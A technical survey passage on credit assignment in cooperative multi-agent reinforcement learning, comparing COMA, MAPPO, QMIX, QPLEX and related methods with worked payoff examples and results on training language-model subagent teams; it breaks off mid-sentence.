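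In an example from Kuba and colleagues, an agent has three actions worth 2, 1 and 100, which it takes with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The variance of the gradient estimate is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the optimal one. The same calculation without a baseline gives about 1,320. COMA removes less than a quarter of the variance in this example because most of the noise comes from the agent's own rare, valuable action rather than from its teammates. Kuba and colleagues point out that this can happen when one agent can undo its teammates' errors with a single move.

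### Learning from the plain team reward

COMA did poorly in later comparisons, most of which used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of battles that appeared in 2019. Kuba and colleagues tested their own baseline on SMAC but ran COMA only on easy maps, citing an earlier benchmark in which it did badly on the harder ones. Amato writes in his 2026 textbook that COMA has been very influential but isn't widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it.

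The most successful of these newer methods do less to assign credit to individual agents than COMA does. They extend proximal policy optimization (PPO), a single-agent method that limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO divides the new probability of the chosen action by the old one, and once this ratio passes a limit, further change no longer improves the training objective. If the limit is 1.2 and an action has a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 in one update brings no further gain.

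In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), a central critic estimates the value of the team's situation, and every agent learns from the same joint advantage. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's advantage comes from a critic that receives only that agent's history, though the agents usually share one network. Both methods use the plain team reward without subtracting a counterfactual baseline. Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported in 2020 that IPPO matched or outperformed the leading joint-learning methods on SMAC with little tuning. According to Amato, both methods perform very well on the standard benchmarks, typically about equally well. A version of MAPPO with hand-picked critic inputs could beat both.

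This is consistent with the theory. The shared reward already gives the right update on average, so credit assignment can help only by making the update less noisy. Averaging over more episodes also reduces the noise, and PPO's small steps make the remaining noise less harmful. Simulated battles are easy to run in large numbers, and the teams are fairly small, with 27 agents in the largest map that Kuba and colleagues used. The noise from a shared reward grows with the size of the team, so these results are weak evidence about teams of several hundred agents.

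The plain reward is not always enough on SMAC either. Kuba and colleagues added their optimal baseline to a multi-agent PPO and raised its win rate on one hard map from zero to 90%. With 27 agents, the baseline cut the variance of the gradient norm by 40%. To make the comparison fair, they left PPO's usual advantage estimator out of both versions, so the version without the optimal baseline was not quite standard MAPPO.

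Rankings from StarCraft may not carry over to other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven algorithms, including COMA, MAPPO and QMIX, on tasks without opponents. In some, such as level-based foraging with large grids, agents must find a target together and then act on it at the same time. Many algorithms that lead on StarCraft or a simulated football game could do worse on these tasks than standard methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted their methods to team games against scripted opponents, where surviving attacks matters more than exploring together.

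COMA's baseline helps little with such exploration, because the advantage stays close to zero until the partners are in place, as the difference reward did in the tightly coupled rover tasks.

A related method does use agent-specific advantages but calculates them in sequence. If both agents in the two-site game choose at random and both go to A, the team gets 10 when the average is 12, so the joint advantage is −2. MAPPO would give both agents −2. COMA would give each agent −3, because its average given the other's choice is 13. These add up to −6, three times the joint advantage. The sequential method gives agent 1 an advantage of +1, because its choice of A raises the expected score from 12 to 13, and gives agent 2 an advantage of −3, because its choice of A then lowers the score from 13 to 10. The two sum to −2, and Kuba and colleagues proved that such sequential advantages always sum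 to the joint advantage.

HAPPO uses this result to update the agents one after another, with each update taking the previous ones into account. Amato notes that this guarantees steady improvement when every agent can observe the full state, although the team may still end up at a poor Nash equilibrium. Updating in sequence addresses the problem of two agents switching at the same time, which no choice of baseline can fix.

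Counterfactual baselines like COMA's are also used in other methods. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes them as widely used and applies the idea to the direct effect of an agent's action. Its method measures this effect and subtracts the average effect over all the actions the agent could have taken. The result is used in an extra reward for actions that influence the team's later response.

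### Learning the reward instead of the return

COMA's critic is hard to train because it learns partly from its own earlier predictions, while the policies it evaluates keep changing. Castellini and colleagues' algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, doesn't use a critic. At each step, it takes the team's immediate reward and subtracts the average immediate reward over the agent's own actions. It then sums these differences over the rest of the episode and uses the total in place of the return in REINFORCE.

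The version for unknown reward functions trains its reward network by ordinary regression, because each step supplies a joint action and the reward that followed. The number of joint actions the network has to cover still grows exponentially with the number of agents. But the algorithm uses the network's predictions only in the subtracted term and uses the real reward in the other term, so an error in the predictions for the current step adds noise without favouring the wrong action. Castellini and colleagues report that their methods can significantly outperform other multi-agent policy gradients, particularly with more agents.

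They also offer a proof that the whole subtracted total is an unbiased baseline, as in COMA. The proof assumes that this total is independent of the agent's current action. This holds for the current step's term, but the later terms depend on the states the team reaches, which the agent's action helps determine.

The token example shows the effect. Suppose agent 2 currently goes for the token worth 10 or the one worth 5 with equal odds.

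| Agent 2's choice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total | Team's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 10 | 10 − 5 = +5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +5 | 10 |
| Go for the 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 15 − 12.5 = +2.5 | −2.5 | 15 |

The total favours the choice that is worse for the team. When agent 2 goes for the 5, its teammate's 10 appears in both terms of the second step and cancels, although that token was still there because agent 2 had left it. An exact COMA critic avoids this error because it includes what the teammate will collect. It values the first move at 10 for taking the larger token and 12.5 for leaving it.

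Subtracting only the current step's average from the full return would restore the proof that the update is unbiased, but the noise from teammates' later rewards would stay in it. When an agent's actions hardly affect what its teammates encounter later, the bias should be small and may be worth accepting for an easier learning problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration (2026)* makes the no-bias argument for language models under the same condition, explicitly assuming that the baseline is independent of the agent's own sampled actions.

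## Value decomposition and the conditions behind QMIX

COMA learns a policy for each agent and discards its critic after training. In value decomposition, each agent learns a value Q_i(h_i, a_i) for each of its actions instead of a separate policy, and after training it takes the action with the highest value. During training, a formula combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into one estimate of the team's return, Q_tot. The algorithm compares Q_tot with what the team received and adjusts all the Q_i together. The designer writes no individual rewards, so this joint adjustment has to assign credit among the agents.

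Q-learning also needs the highest value available at the next step. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, too many to search. If the best joint action always consists of each agent's own best action, the algorithm only has to check 100 values, ten per agent.

### What IGM requires

*QTRAN* (2019) gave this condition its name, Individual-Global-Max (IGM). Per-agent values satisfy IGM for a joint value Q at the joint history h if

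argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n))

where argmax picks out the action with the highest value. IGM looks a little like factoredness, but the two conditions compare different things.

| | Factoredness | IGM |
|---|---|---|
| What it relates | An agent's reward and the team objective G | Per-agent values and a joint value |
| Which actions it covers | Every pair of an agent's actions | Only the best ones |
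| What the teammates do | Anything, as long as it stays fixed | Each takes its own best action |

A payoff table from *QTRAN* shows the difference. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each agent values A at 1 and the other actions at 0. These values satisfy IGM, because (A, A) is the best cell, but if used as rewards they would not be factored. If the partner is at B, an agent that switches from B to A raises its own value from 0 to 1 and lowers the team's score from 0 to −12. IGM permits this because it only covers the case where the partner also takes its own highest-valued action.

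The reverse doesn't hold either. The shared score G is a factored reward, but in this game an agent's best action under G depends on what its partner does.

IGM is also a condition on a learned estimate, so a method can satisfy it even when its Q_tot is inaccurate. The agents' greedy actions then jointly maximize Q_tot but may not maximize the true return.

When several joint actions tie for best, whether per-agent values can satisfy IGM can depend on how IGM is defined. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the set of best joint actions to equal the set of all combinations of the agents' best actions. No per-agent values meet this requirement in the two-site game. Its best joint actions are (A, B) and (B, A), so each agent would have to rate A and B equally, but then (A, A) and (B, B) would count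 as best too. A looser version only requires every combination of the agents' best actions to be among the best joint actions. The agents can meet it if agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B.

### Sums and monotonic mixing

Sunehag and colleagues proposed the simplest decomposition in 2017. Their value decomposition networks (VDN) add the values up:

Q_tot(h, a) = Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i)

IGM holds because the sum is largest when each term is largest. Only the sum needs to be accurate, so an individual Q_i need not equal agent i's expected return.

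Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, pointed out that IGM doesn't need a sum. Any formula works if Q_tot never falls when one of the Q_i rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

The proof changes one agent's action at a time. Let a_i* be the action that maximizes Q_i, and start from any joint action. Replacing agent 1's action with a_1* can't lower Q_1, so it can't lower Q_tot. The same is true for each remaining agent in turn. The result is (a_1*, …, a_n*), whose Q_tot is at least as high as that of the starting joint action. Since we could have started from any joint action, none has a higher Q_tot.

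Monotonicity is sufficient for IGM but not necessary, as the *QTRAN* table shows. In that table, values that favour A satisfy IGM, but no monotonic formula can reproduce the payoffs. If agent 1 switches from B to A, the payoff rises by 20 when its partner is at A and falls by 12 when its partner is at B. A monotonic Q_tot cannot rise in one case and fall in the other. Rashid and colleagues describe the cases that monotonicity excludes as those in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step.

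QMIX has three parts:

- An agent network for each agent takes in the agent's observations and last action, keeps a memory of earlier ones, and outputs Q_i for each action.
- A mixing network combines the chosen actions' values into Q_tot. Its weights can't be negative, which makes it monotonic, but the constants it adds (biases) can be.
- Hypernetworks, which are small networks that output the weights of another network, take in the true state and produce the mixing weights. Taking absolute values keeps the weights from being negative.

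QMIX feeds the state to the hypernetworks so that Q_tot can rise or fall as a state variable increases. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, Q_tot could never fall as a state variable increased, which makes no sense for a variable like the enemy's health.

Training minimises the squared error

(y − Q_tot(h, a, s))², with y = r + γ max Q_tot(h′, a′, s′)

over past steps sampled from a store of recent episodes. The maximum comes from a slightly older copy of the networks, which keeps the target steady, and IGM lets the algorithm find it by taking each agent's best action separately. The error then flows back through the mixing network to the agents. Agent i's share is proportional to ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, so an agent whose value hardly matters in the current state gets hardly any correction. After training, the team needs only the agent networks.

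Rashid and colleagues used a two-step game to show the benefit of QMIX's extra flexibility over VDN. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables, and both agents then choose A or B in that table. Every entry in one table is 7. In the other, the team gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN estimated the value of the best cell in the second table at 6.51 instead of 8, so agent 1 chose the table of 7s. QMIX learned a value of 8.00 for that cell, and the team earned 8.

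VDN's error comes from representing joint values as sums. The best additive fit to 0, 1, 1 and 8 is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN's agents would still have chosen correctly inside the second table, since 6.5 is the highest of the four. Agent 1 chose wrongly one step earlier, when it compared 6.5 with 7. A decomposition can therefore identify the best joint action within a state but still steer the team away from that state by undervaluing it.

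### Fitting the two-site game

In the two-site game, each agent's best choice depends on where its partner goes at the same moment, so neither a sum nor a monotonic mixture of per-agent values can represent the team payoff. The table gives the closest fits when the data contain every joint action equally often.

| Agent 1, Agent 2 | G | Best additive fit | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 14 | 14 |
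| A, B | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| B, A | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| B, B | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Total squared error | | 64 | 24 |

In the additive fit, each agent values A at 7 and B at 5. For the monotonic fit, suppose both agents rank A above B. The value of (A, A) must then be at least as high as the values of (A, B) and (B, A). The true values are 10, 16 and 16, which violate this condition, so the closest allowed fit replaces all three with their average, 14. The value of (B, B) stays at 6 because it is already the lowest. The other rankings fit worse, with a total squared error of 50.7 if the agents prefer different sites and 66.7 if both prefer B.

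The VDN and QMIX fits each lead both agents to choose A, so the pair earns 10 instead of 16, even though QMIX's error is less than half of VDN's.

The difference rewards for this game are factored, and the site with the higher reward depends on where the partner is. The learned value Q_1 doesn't take the partner's action as an input, so it is 7 for A and 5 for B wherever the partner goes. If these values were agent 1's reward, the degree of factoredness would be 0.5, the same as for rewarding the agent by site.

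Agents with difference rewards also move toward A at first, because A has a higher average reward while the partner chooses at random. But once the partner has settled at A, the reward for A drops to 0 and the agent has a reason to leave. The values learned by VDN and QMIX can change this way only if the data change.

### What a sum of values learns

The additive fit has a close connection to difference rewards, which *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) worked out. Suppose that every agent sees the full state and that the agents' choices in the data are independent of one another. Apart from terms that cancel in the sum, the best additive fit then gives each agent

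Q_i(a_i) = [average of G when i takes a_i − average of G] + (average of G) / n

where the averages run over the data. In Q-learning, the target y replaces G. For the two-site game, the formula gives 13 − 12 + 6 = 7 for A and 11 − 12 + 6 = 5 for B, as above.

The part in brackets is a difference reward, averaged over what the teammates did. It subtracts the value of a default policy that picks each action as often as it appears in the data. In the two-site game, the brackets give +1 for A and −1 for B, which are the averages of the aristocrat utility. VDN therefore learns an averaged version of the credit that COMA computes, without anyone specifying a default action. But averaging removes the dependence on the partner that made the difference reward factored.

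The additive fit also departs from difference rewards in its last term, which is a constant. If the team gets 1 whatever the agents do, a difference reward gives each of the n agents 0, while the additive fit gives each 1/n. The constant doesn't affect policy gradients, but Q-learning needs it because the agents' values have to add up to the team's total.

The independence condition matters too. Suppose the data contain only (A, B) and (B, A), in equal numbers. Every observed outcome is then 16, and the additive fit assigns a value of 8 to each site for each agent. This matches the data exactly but predicts 16 for (A, A), which is worth 10.

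The same paper shows that Q-learning with a sum of per-agent values may fail to converge when the data come from a different policy than the one being learned. In a small game that illustrates the problem, two agents earn a reward of 1 on each step where at least one chooses A, and the game ends with no reward if both choose B. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing A is worth 10.

Let V be the current estimate of the value of (A, A). The target is T = 1 + 0.9V for the three joint actions that include A and 0 for (B, B). With uniform data, the best additive fit gives (A, A) a value of 1.25T, so the next estimate is 1.25 + 1.125V. Because 1.125 is greater than 1, the estimate grows without bound. The same happens for any discount of 0.8 or above.

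The inflation is much smaller when the data are closer to the agents' own behaviour. If both agents choose A except for 10% of the time, when they choose at random, the fit inflates the target by only 0.25% and the estimate settles near the true value. A monotonic mixture, which is a richer formula, can represent this game exactly, so it causes no inflation.

### Loosening the restriction

On the *QTRAN* table, the best additive fit with uniform data assigns its lowest value, −6.2, to (A, A) and −3.6 to each of the four cells without A. VDN's agents therefore avoid A and earn 0 instead of 8.

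Two quite different monotonic fits are almost equally good. If both agents rank A last, the best fit assigns −8 to the five cells that involve A and 0 to the other four, with a mean squared error of 35.6. If both rank A first, the best fit assigns (A, A) its true value of 8 and every other cell −6, with an error of 32. The second fit, which leads the agents to the payoff of 8, is slightly better, but the QMIX network trained for the *QTRAN* comparison ended up near the first.

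A small change to the table removes even this chance. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a table with 3 instead of 0 at (B, B) and 5 instead of 0 at (C, C). The best fit that ranks A first now has a mean squared error of 45.6. The best fit overall has an error of 36.2, and it leads the team to choose (C, C) and receive 5.

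Three methods try to remove the restriction, each in a different way.

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the monotonic mixture but weights errors unequally. It gives full weight to joint actions that look better than the current best one, or better than Q_tot currently estimates, and a small weight α to the rest. The fit can then be badly wrong about poor joint actions as long as it is right about good ones. To tell which joint actions look good, the method trains a second network without the monotonic restriction, which takes more computation. The paper attributes some of its weaker results to that network's design. It proves that two such weightings recover the best joint action for any Q, but according to Baisero and colleagues the theory covers only teams whose agents see the full state.

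**QTRAN** keeps VDN's sum but doesn't require it to equal the true joint value. It needs three things: the sum of the Q_i, an unrestricted joint value Q, and a correction V(h). They must satisfy

Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i) − Q(h, a) + V(h) = 0 for the agents' own best actions, and ≥ 0 for all others.

In the payoff table, each agent can value A at 4 and the other actions at 0, with V at 0. The sum is then 8 for (A, A), which is correct, and 4 for the cells worth −12. This large overestimate is allowed because the sum may overestimate any joint action that the agents don't choose. Both agents pick A, and the method found (A, A), the best cell, in *QTRAN*'s experiment.

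The inequality is hard to enforce. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that solving it exactly requires considering every joint action, which takes far too much computation. QTRAN instead adds penalties to the training loss, but these are hard to optimise in complex games. Amato adds that QTRAN's proofs show that it satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every function that does.

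**QPLEX** splits each agent's values into the value of its best action, V_i, and a shortfall A_i = Q_i − V_i, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. In simplified form the joint value is

Q_tot(h, a) = Σ V_i(h) + Σ λ_i(h, a) A_i(h_i, a_i), with every λ_i > 0

The weights λ_i may depend on the whole joint action. For any allowed weights, Q_tot is highest exactly when every shortfall is zero, so IGM holds. Because the weights have no other restrictions, QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies IGM, but it needs a large and complicated mixing network.

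Baisero and colleagues asked which part of QPLEX does the work, and found that one positive weight is enough:

Q(h, a) = w(h, a) × A(h, a) + b(h), with w > 0

QFIX takes the joint shortfall from a simpler method, such as VDN or QMIX, multiplies it by a positive weight that can differ for each joint action, and subtracts the result from b, the value of the best joint action. The name refers to this extra layer, which "fixes" the simpler method. In the two-site game, suppose agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B, each with a shortfall of 1 for the other site, and b is 16. A weight of 6 at (A, A) gives 10, a weight of 10 at (B, B) gives 6, and a weight near zero at (B, A) gives almost 16. The fit can be made arbitrarily close to exact, and the agents split up.

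An additive version, Q+FIX, was tested on SMACv2, a later edition of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge that varies unit types between battles. The tests covered nine scenarios with five training runs each. Adding the layer to VDN and QMIX raised the performance of both to about the level of QPLEX or slightly above it, with more stable training. The VDN version also used far fewer parameters than QPLEX.

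| Mixing network | Parameters, 5 against 5 (Protoss units) | Parameters, 20 against 20 (Protoss units) |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX on VDN | 20,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX on QMIX | 54,000 | 743,000 |

The networks are small, so Q+FIX is unlikely to have done better just by being bigger. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook meals together, the version built on QMIX did best, so which simpler method it builds on still matters in some tasks.

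### Getting stuck at the wrong joint action

Training can fail to find the right answer even when the method can represent it. Tao and colleagues explain why by treating training as a loop. The agents' current highest-valued actions influence the data they collect and, in some methods, the weights in the loss. Fitting the values under these influences then determines the next highest-valued actions. If this process returns the same joint action, that action is a stable point, and training can end at any stable point.

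The two-site game has such a loop even with VDN. Suppose each agent goes to its favourite site, except that with probability ε it picks a site at random. If both favour A, each agent's partner is at A with probability 1 − ε/2. B is the better choice when that probability exceeds 5/8, so for any ε below 0.75 the new fit makes both agents favour B. The next fit makes both favour A again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If one agent favours A and the other B, the fit keeps those preferences and the team keeps earning 16.

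When ε is above 0.75, the outcomes reverse. (A, A) becomes stable, and the team is stuck at 10. More exploration makes the result worse here, which fits Mahajan and colleagues' finding that random exploration worsens QMIX's failures to learn the best policy. Their method, MAVEN, has the agents share a random signal at the start of each episode so they explore together, but this requires communication at the first step.

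Tao and colleagues found a different weakness in each of the more flexible methods.

In weighted QMIX, the best joint action may not be stable for any α. The two-site game with uniform data is an example. When (A, B) is the current best, it has a weight of 1 and the other three joint actions have a weight of α. If the agents rank different sites first, the fit gives (A, B) its true value of 16 and the others 10.7, with a weighted error of 50.7α. If both agents rank A first, the fit gives almost 16 to all three joint actions that include A, and the error is below 36α. The second error is smaller, so the fit leads both agents to choose A. This is compatible with the proof in *Weighted QMIX*, because (A, B) ties for the highest Q_tot, but each agent acts on its own values, which are highest for A.

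QPLEX has several stable points, and some of them are bad. If both agents currently favour A, no joint action can have a higher value than (A, A), because shortfalls are never positive. The best fit under that constraint is the same as QMIX's, with 14 for (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A), and 6 for (B, B). QPLEX reaches it by shrinking the weights λ for (A, B) and (B, A) toward zero, which also shrinks the signal that would have changed the agents' preferences.

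A third method, ResQ, adds a non-positive correction to a monotonic mixture. ResQ's only stable point is the best joint action, but the stability is weak, so training can find that action and then lose it.

Tao and colleagues' method, MRVF, chooses in several rounds. In their version of the payoff table, the first round picks the cell worth 5. The method then subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves the 8, now worth 3, as the only positive payoff. The second round picks that cell. The third round brings no improvement, so the process stops.

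One test of MRVF was a hunting task in which eight agents catch prey, each catch takes at least two of them, and an agent that tries alone is punished. With no punishment, every method did well. As the punishment grew to −5, agents trained with the existing methods learned not to try and earned about zero. Weighted QMIX worked only with moderate punishment, and ResQ's results fluctuated. MRVF did best throughout. Another test used random one-step games with three agents and five actions, where only five of the 125 joint actions had a positive payoff. QMIX earned close to the smallest positive payoff, QTRAN and weighted QMIX did moderately well, and MRVF reached the best payoff every time.

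Part of MRVF's advantage comes from an easier setting. Between rounds, every agent learns what the others have provisionally chosen, and the team uses a joint value network to decide when to stop. QMIX's agents act without knowing the others' choices and without a joint value network. MRVF therefore suits teams that can communicate at every step, and its results are weak evidence of how well agents could do with only their own histories.

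### When agents see different things

IGM has to hold at every joint history, but each Q_i depends only on agent i's own history. Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors. Only agent 2 can see a sign showing which door, and only agent 1 can open a door. The true joint value is highest for opening the left door after one sign and the right door after the other. Agent 1's history is the same in both cases, so Q_1 is highest for the same door in both, and IGM for the true joint value must fail at one of the two joint histories.

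QMIX's mixing network receives the sign as part of the state during training. Suppose agent 1 favours the left door. When the prize is on the left, the mixture can fit the true values of 10 for left and 0 for right. When the prize is on the right, the true values are 0 for left and 10 for right, and the closest monotonic fit is 5 for both. The estimated value of agent 1's choice therefore averages 7.5 over the two cases, while the team earns 5 on average. Q-learning then passes the inflated estimate back to earlier decisions.

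Rashid and colleagues explain in the appendix to their 2018 paper that, with full information, QMIX can represent any monotonic combination of per-agent values. With partial information, they note, an agent may rank its actions wrongly for the true state, and the mixing network can't correct the ranking.

Using the state causes fewer problems in value decomposition than in COMA, whose state-only critic can bias the agents' updates. Amato explains that the state adds no bias in value decomposition because it supplements the histories, and each agent still chooses actions by its own Q_i. However, using the state can limit which functions a method can represent. The usual implementations of QPLEX compute their weights from the state alone, without the joint history, and Marchesini and colleagues showed that these versions can no longer represent every function that satisfies IGM. They still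 satisfy IGM and often perform well. Computing the weights from both the history and the state restores the full range, and Baisero and colleagues reach the same conclusion for QFIX.

### Results on StarCraft

Rashid and colleagues first tested QMIX in 2018 on six small StarCraft II battles against the game's built-in AI at medium difficulty, with 20 training runs of each method. Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently. VDN learned to concentrate fire on one enemy at a time, which was enough to match QMIX with eight marines on each side. QMIX did best overall, and its lead was largest on mixed maps, where the team had different types of unit. On the two largest mixed maps, VDN did worse than a simple rule of attacking the closest enemy. On one mixed map, QMIX's close-range units learned to block the enemy's close-range fighters while its long-range units fired from a safe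 distance.

The comparison also separated the two things QMIX adds to VDN, a non-linear mixture and the state. With identical units, the non-linear mixture wasn't always necessary. With mixed units, the method needed both. Without the state, QMIX did about as well as VDN or slightly better.

Their 2020 paper reported that QMIX beat independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA on SMAC, while QTRAN did poorly, although it can represent far more value functions than QMIX. Tao and colleagues suggest that QMIX does well on SMAC despite its restrictions because changing one agent's action on a single step has little effect on the result of a battle, so the payoffs are close to monotonic. In their hunting task, a lone attempt by one agent is punished, so the payoffs are not close to monotonic.

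Since then, rankings have varied with the study and the benchmark. Tao and colleagues counted the SMAC scenarios in which each method was best or worst, treating close results as ties. MRVF was among the best in six scenarios, QMIX in three, and QPLEX and QTRAN in one each. QPLEX was among the worst in three and QTRAN in five. On SMACv2, Baisero and colleagues found VDN uncompetitive, while QMIX often learned quickly at first and then levelled off below the best methods. QPLEX did very well in some scenarios but trained unstably in others.

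Amato's 2026 textbook puts QPLEX among the best current methods for centralised training with decentralised execution. It also says that QPLEX and MAPPO, which learns from the plain team reward, are more widely used than weighted QMIX. Baisero, Amato and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether value decomposition is the best approach to decentralised control.

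## Outcome, subtask and mixed rewards for language-model subagents

COMA's baseline and QMIX's maximum both need a list of an agent's actions that is short enough to go through. A language model's action is usually a whole message, such as a search report or a program, and nobody can list every message it might write. Training therefore relies on samples. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets the advantage

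A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

The group's average acts as the baseline.

Language-model agents also tend to act in sequence. A subagent's report becomes part of the orchestrator's prompt, and everything the orchestrator writes afterwards depends on it, so it would make no sense to change the report while keeping those later messages fixed. A reward is therefore factored here if it and G rank an agent's messages the same way once the rest of the team has responded, which Wolpert and colleagues' definition already allows for.

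The orchestrator also decides what the subtasks are, whereas a rover's points of interest exist whatever the rovers do. If the orchestrator asks the wrong question, a subagent can earn its full subtask reward by answering perfectly and still contribute nothing to the team objective. If the orchestrator is also rewarded for completed subtasks, it can raise its reward by setting easier ones.

The agents often share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, which can make a shared score much easier to learn from. An example is Bagnell and Ng's two-action problem with a shared average score, in the case where the same action is right for every agent. With separate weights, each agent needs about 32 trials to detect its own effect in a team of nine, and about 400 in a team of 100. With shared weights, the agents' updates add up. When most agents choose correctly, the score is above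 average and the combined update favours the right action. The update also favours the right action when most choose wrongly, because the below-average score moves the weights away from the wrong one. No trial moves the weights toward the wrong action, however large the team is.

This benefit depends on the agents facing the same choice. If the right action differs from agent to agent, as in the proof of the lower bound, the model has to learn a separate answer for each prompt and the noise returns. A team of specialists lies somewhere in between, because what the model learns about using a search tool applies to every agent, but what it learns about when to delegate applies only to the orchestrator.

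### The team outcome for every agent

The simplest scheme rewards every agent with the final result of the whole task. MAGRPO, a 2025 method, extends GRPO to do this. The team attempts the same task several times, the algorithm scores each joint result, and all the agents' responses within an attempt get the same group-relative advantage. The reward is G itself, so the only open question is whether agents can learn from it.

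Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Avalon-M1*. An orchestrator, which they call the CEO, can create up to eight specialist subagents and choose each one's role and tools. All the agents run on the same model, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. They share a file system and a message board, and can read one another's full records.

Each team attempts a task 16 times. The algorithm adds up the agents' rewards in each attempt, compares the total with the average over the 16 attempts, and applies the resulting advantage to every token the agents wrote in that attempt. It does not estimate each agent's contribution.

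A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel, because a faster team gets further before time runs out. Without a limit, a team that does everything in sequence earns the same reward as one that finishes in a third of the time. Many of the 147 training environments give partial scores, such as the share of tests that a program passes. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during the 200 training steps.

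The training reward is the task score with a penalty when the orchestrator creates fewer subagents than its budget allows. This gives the orchestrator an incentive to add subagents even when they make the result worse, so the reward isn't quite factored with respect to the task itself.

During training, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The table gives some of the trained model's results in percent. The last two columns are controls: one agent that must write as many tokens as the team, and eight agents that work separately, after which the same model picks one of their answers.

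| Benchmark | One agent | Team, up to eight subagents | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (programming) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
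| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, which had not trained in this set-up, each did worse as a team than alone on 12 of the 16. This suggests that the training taught the model to work as a team, although Zarov and colleagues note that the other models may simply have had trouble with unfamiliar tools.

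Much of the team's advantage comes from writing more tokens. On the benchmarks where the team beat the single agent, a single agent given the same number of tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate attempts came within a point of the team on average. The team's clearer benefit is speed. By an estimate that assumes fixed rates for reading and writing tokens, it took about a third as long as the token-matched agent and just over half as long as the separate attempts.

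Zarov and colleagues conclude that per-agent credit isn't needed to learn useful teamwork in settings like theirs, citing the StarCraft results of IPPO and MAPPO. Their own evidence supports the conclusion as worded, but they didn't train the same teams with per-agent credit, so training with a plain shared reward may still be slower or reach a lower score. They also didn't train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation for comparison.

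The shared reward needed a lot of data. Each update used 3,200 team attempts at first (200 groups of 16) and up to 14,400 later (900 groups of 16). Zarov and colleagues estimate that even larger batches would have helped. They list three sources of noise: episodes can run to millions of tokens, each episode involves several agents, and each kind of task gets only a small share of a batch. They don't know whether the recipe would work for hundreds of agents.

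### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot avoided the problem in Kimi K2.5 by training the orchestrator and keeping the subagents frozen, citing ambiguous credit assignment and instability. The frozen subagents are part of the orchestrator's environment. Only the orchestrator learns, so the subagents' behaviour doesn't change during training, and the final result is both the orchestrator's own reward and G. Subagents that fail at random still add noise.

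Kimi's orchestrator reward has three terms:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The main term, r_perf, scores the final result. The term r_parallel rewards launching subagents, because an orchestrator that is still bad at delegating tends to do all the work itself. The term r_finish rewards completed subtasks, which discourages launching subagents with nothing useful to do.

Both auxiliary terms can conflict with G. An orchestrator can earn r_parallel by launching subagents for a job that one agent would do better, and r_finish by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only r_perf remains and the reward is factored. As with the rover curriculum, the last phase has to correct any behavior learned earlier that lowers G.

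Puppeteer, a 2025 system, also trains a central orchestrator to choose which agent acts next. The orchestrator's reward combines answer quality with a penalty for computation. If the designer wants to limit computation, that penalty belongs in G and causes no conflict.

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the orchestrator more precise feedback. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, called a milestone, then plans the subtasks for it and assigns them to frozen subagents. During training, the algorithm returns to one of these decisions, keeps everything before it, samples a new decision and reruns the rest of the task. It then estimates how good a decision was from several runs that share it.

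A decision's performance reward depends on how many runs followed it, n, and how many of them succeeded, k. It is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision that failed n times out of n, starting from no prior knowledge of either rate. In closed form,

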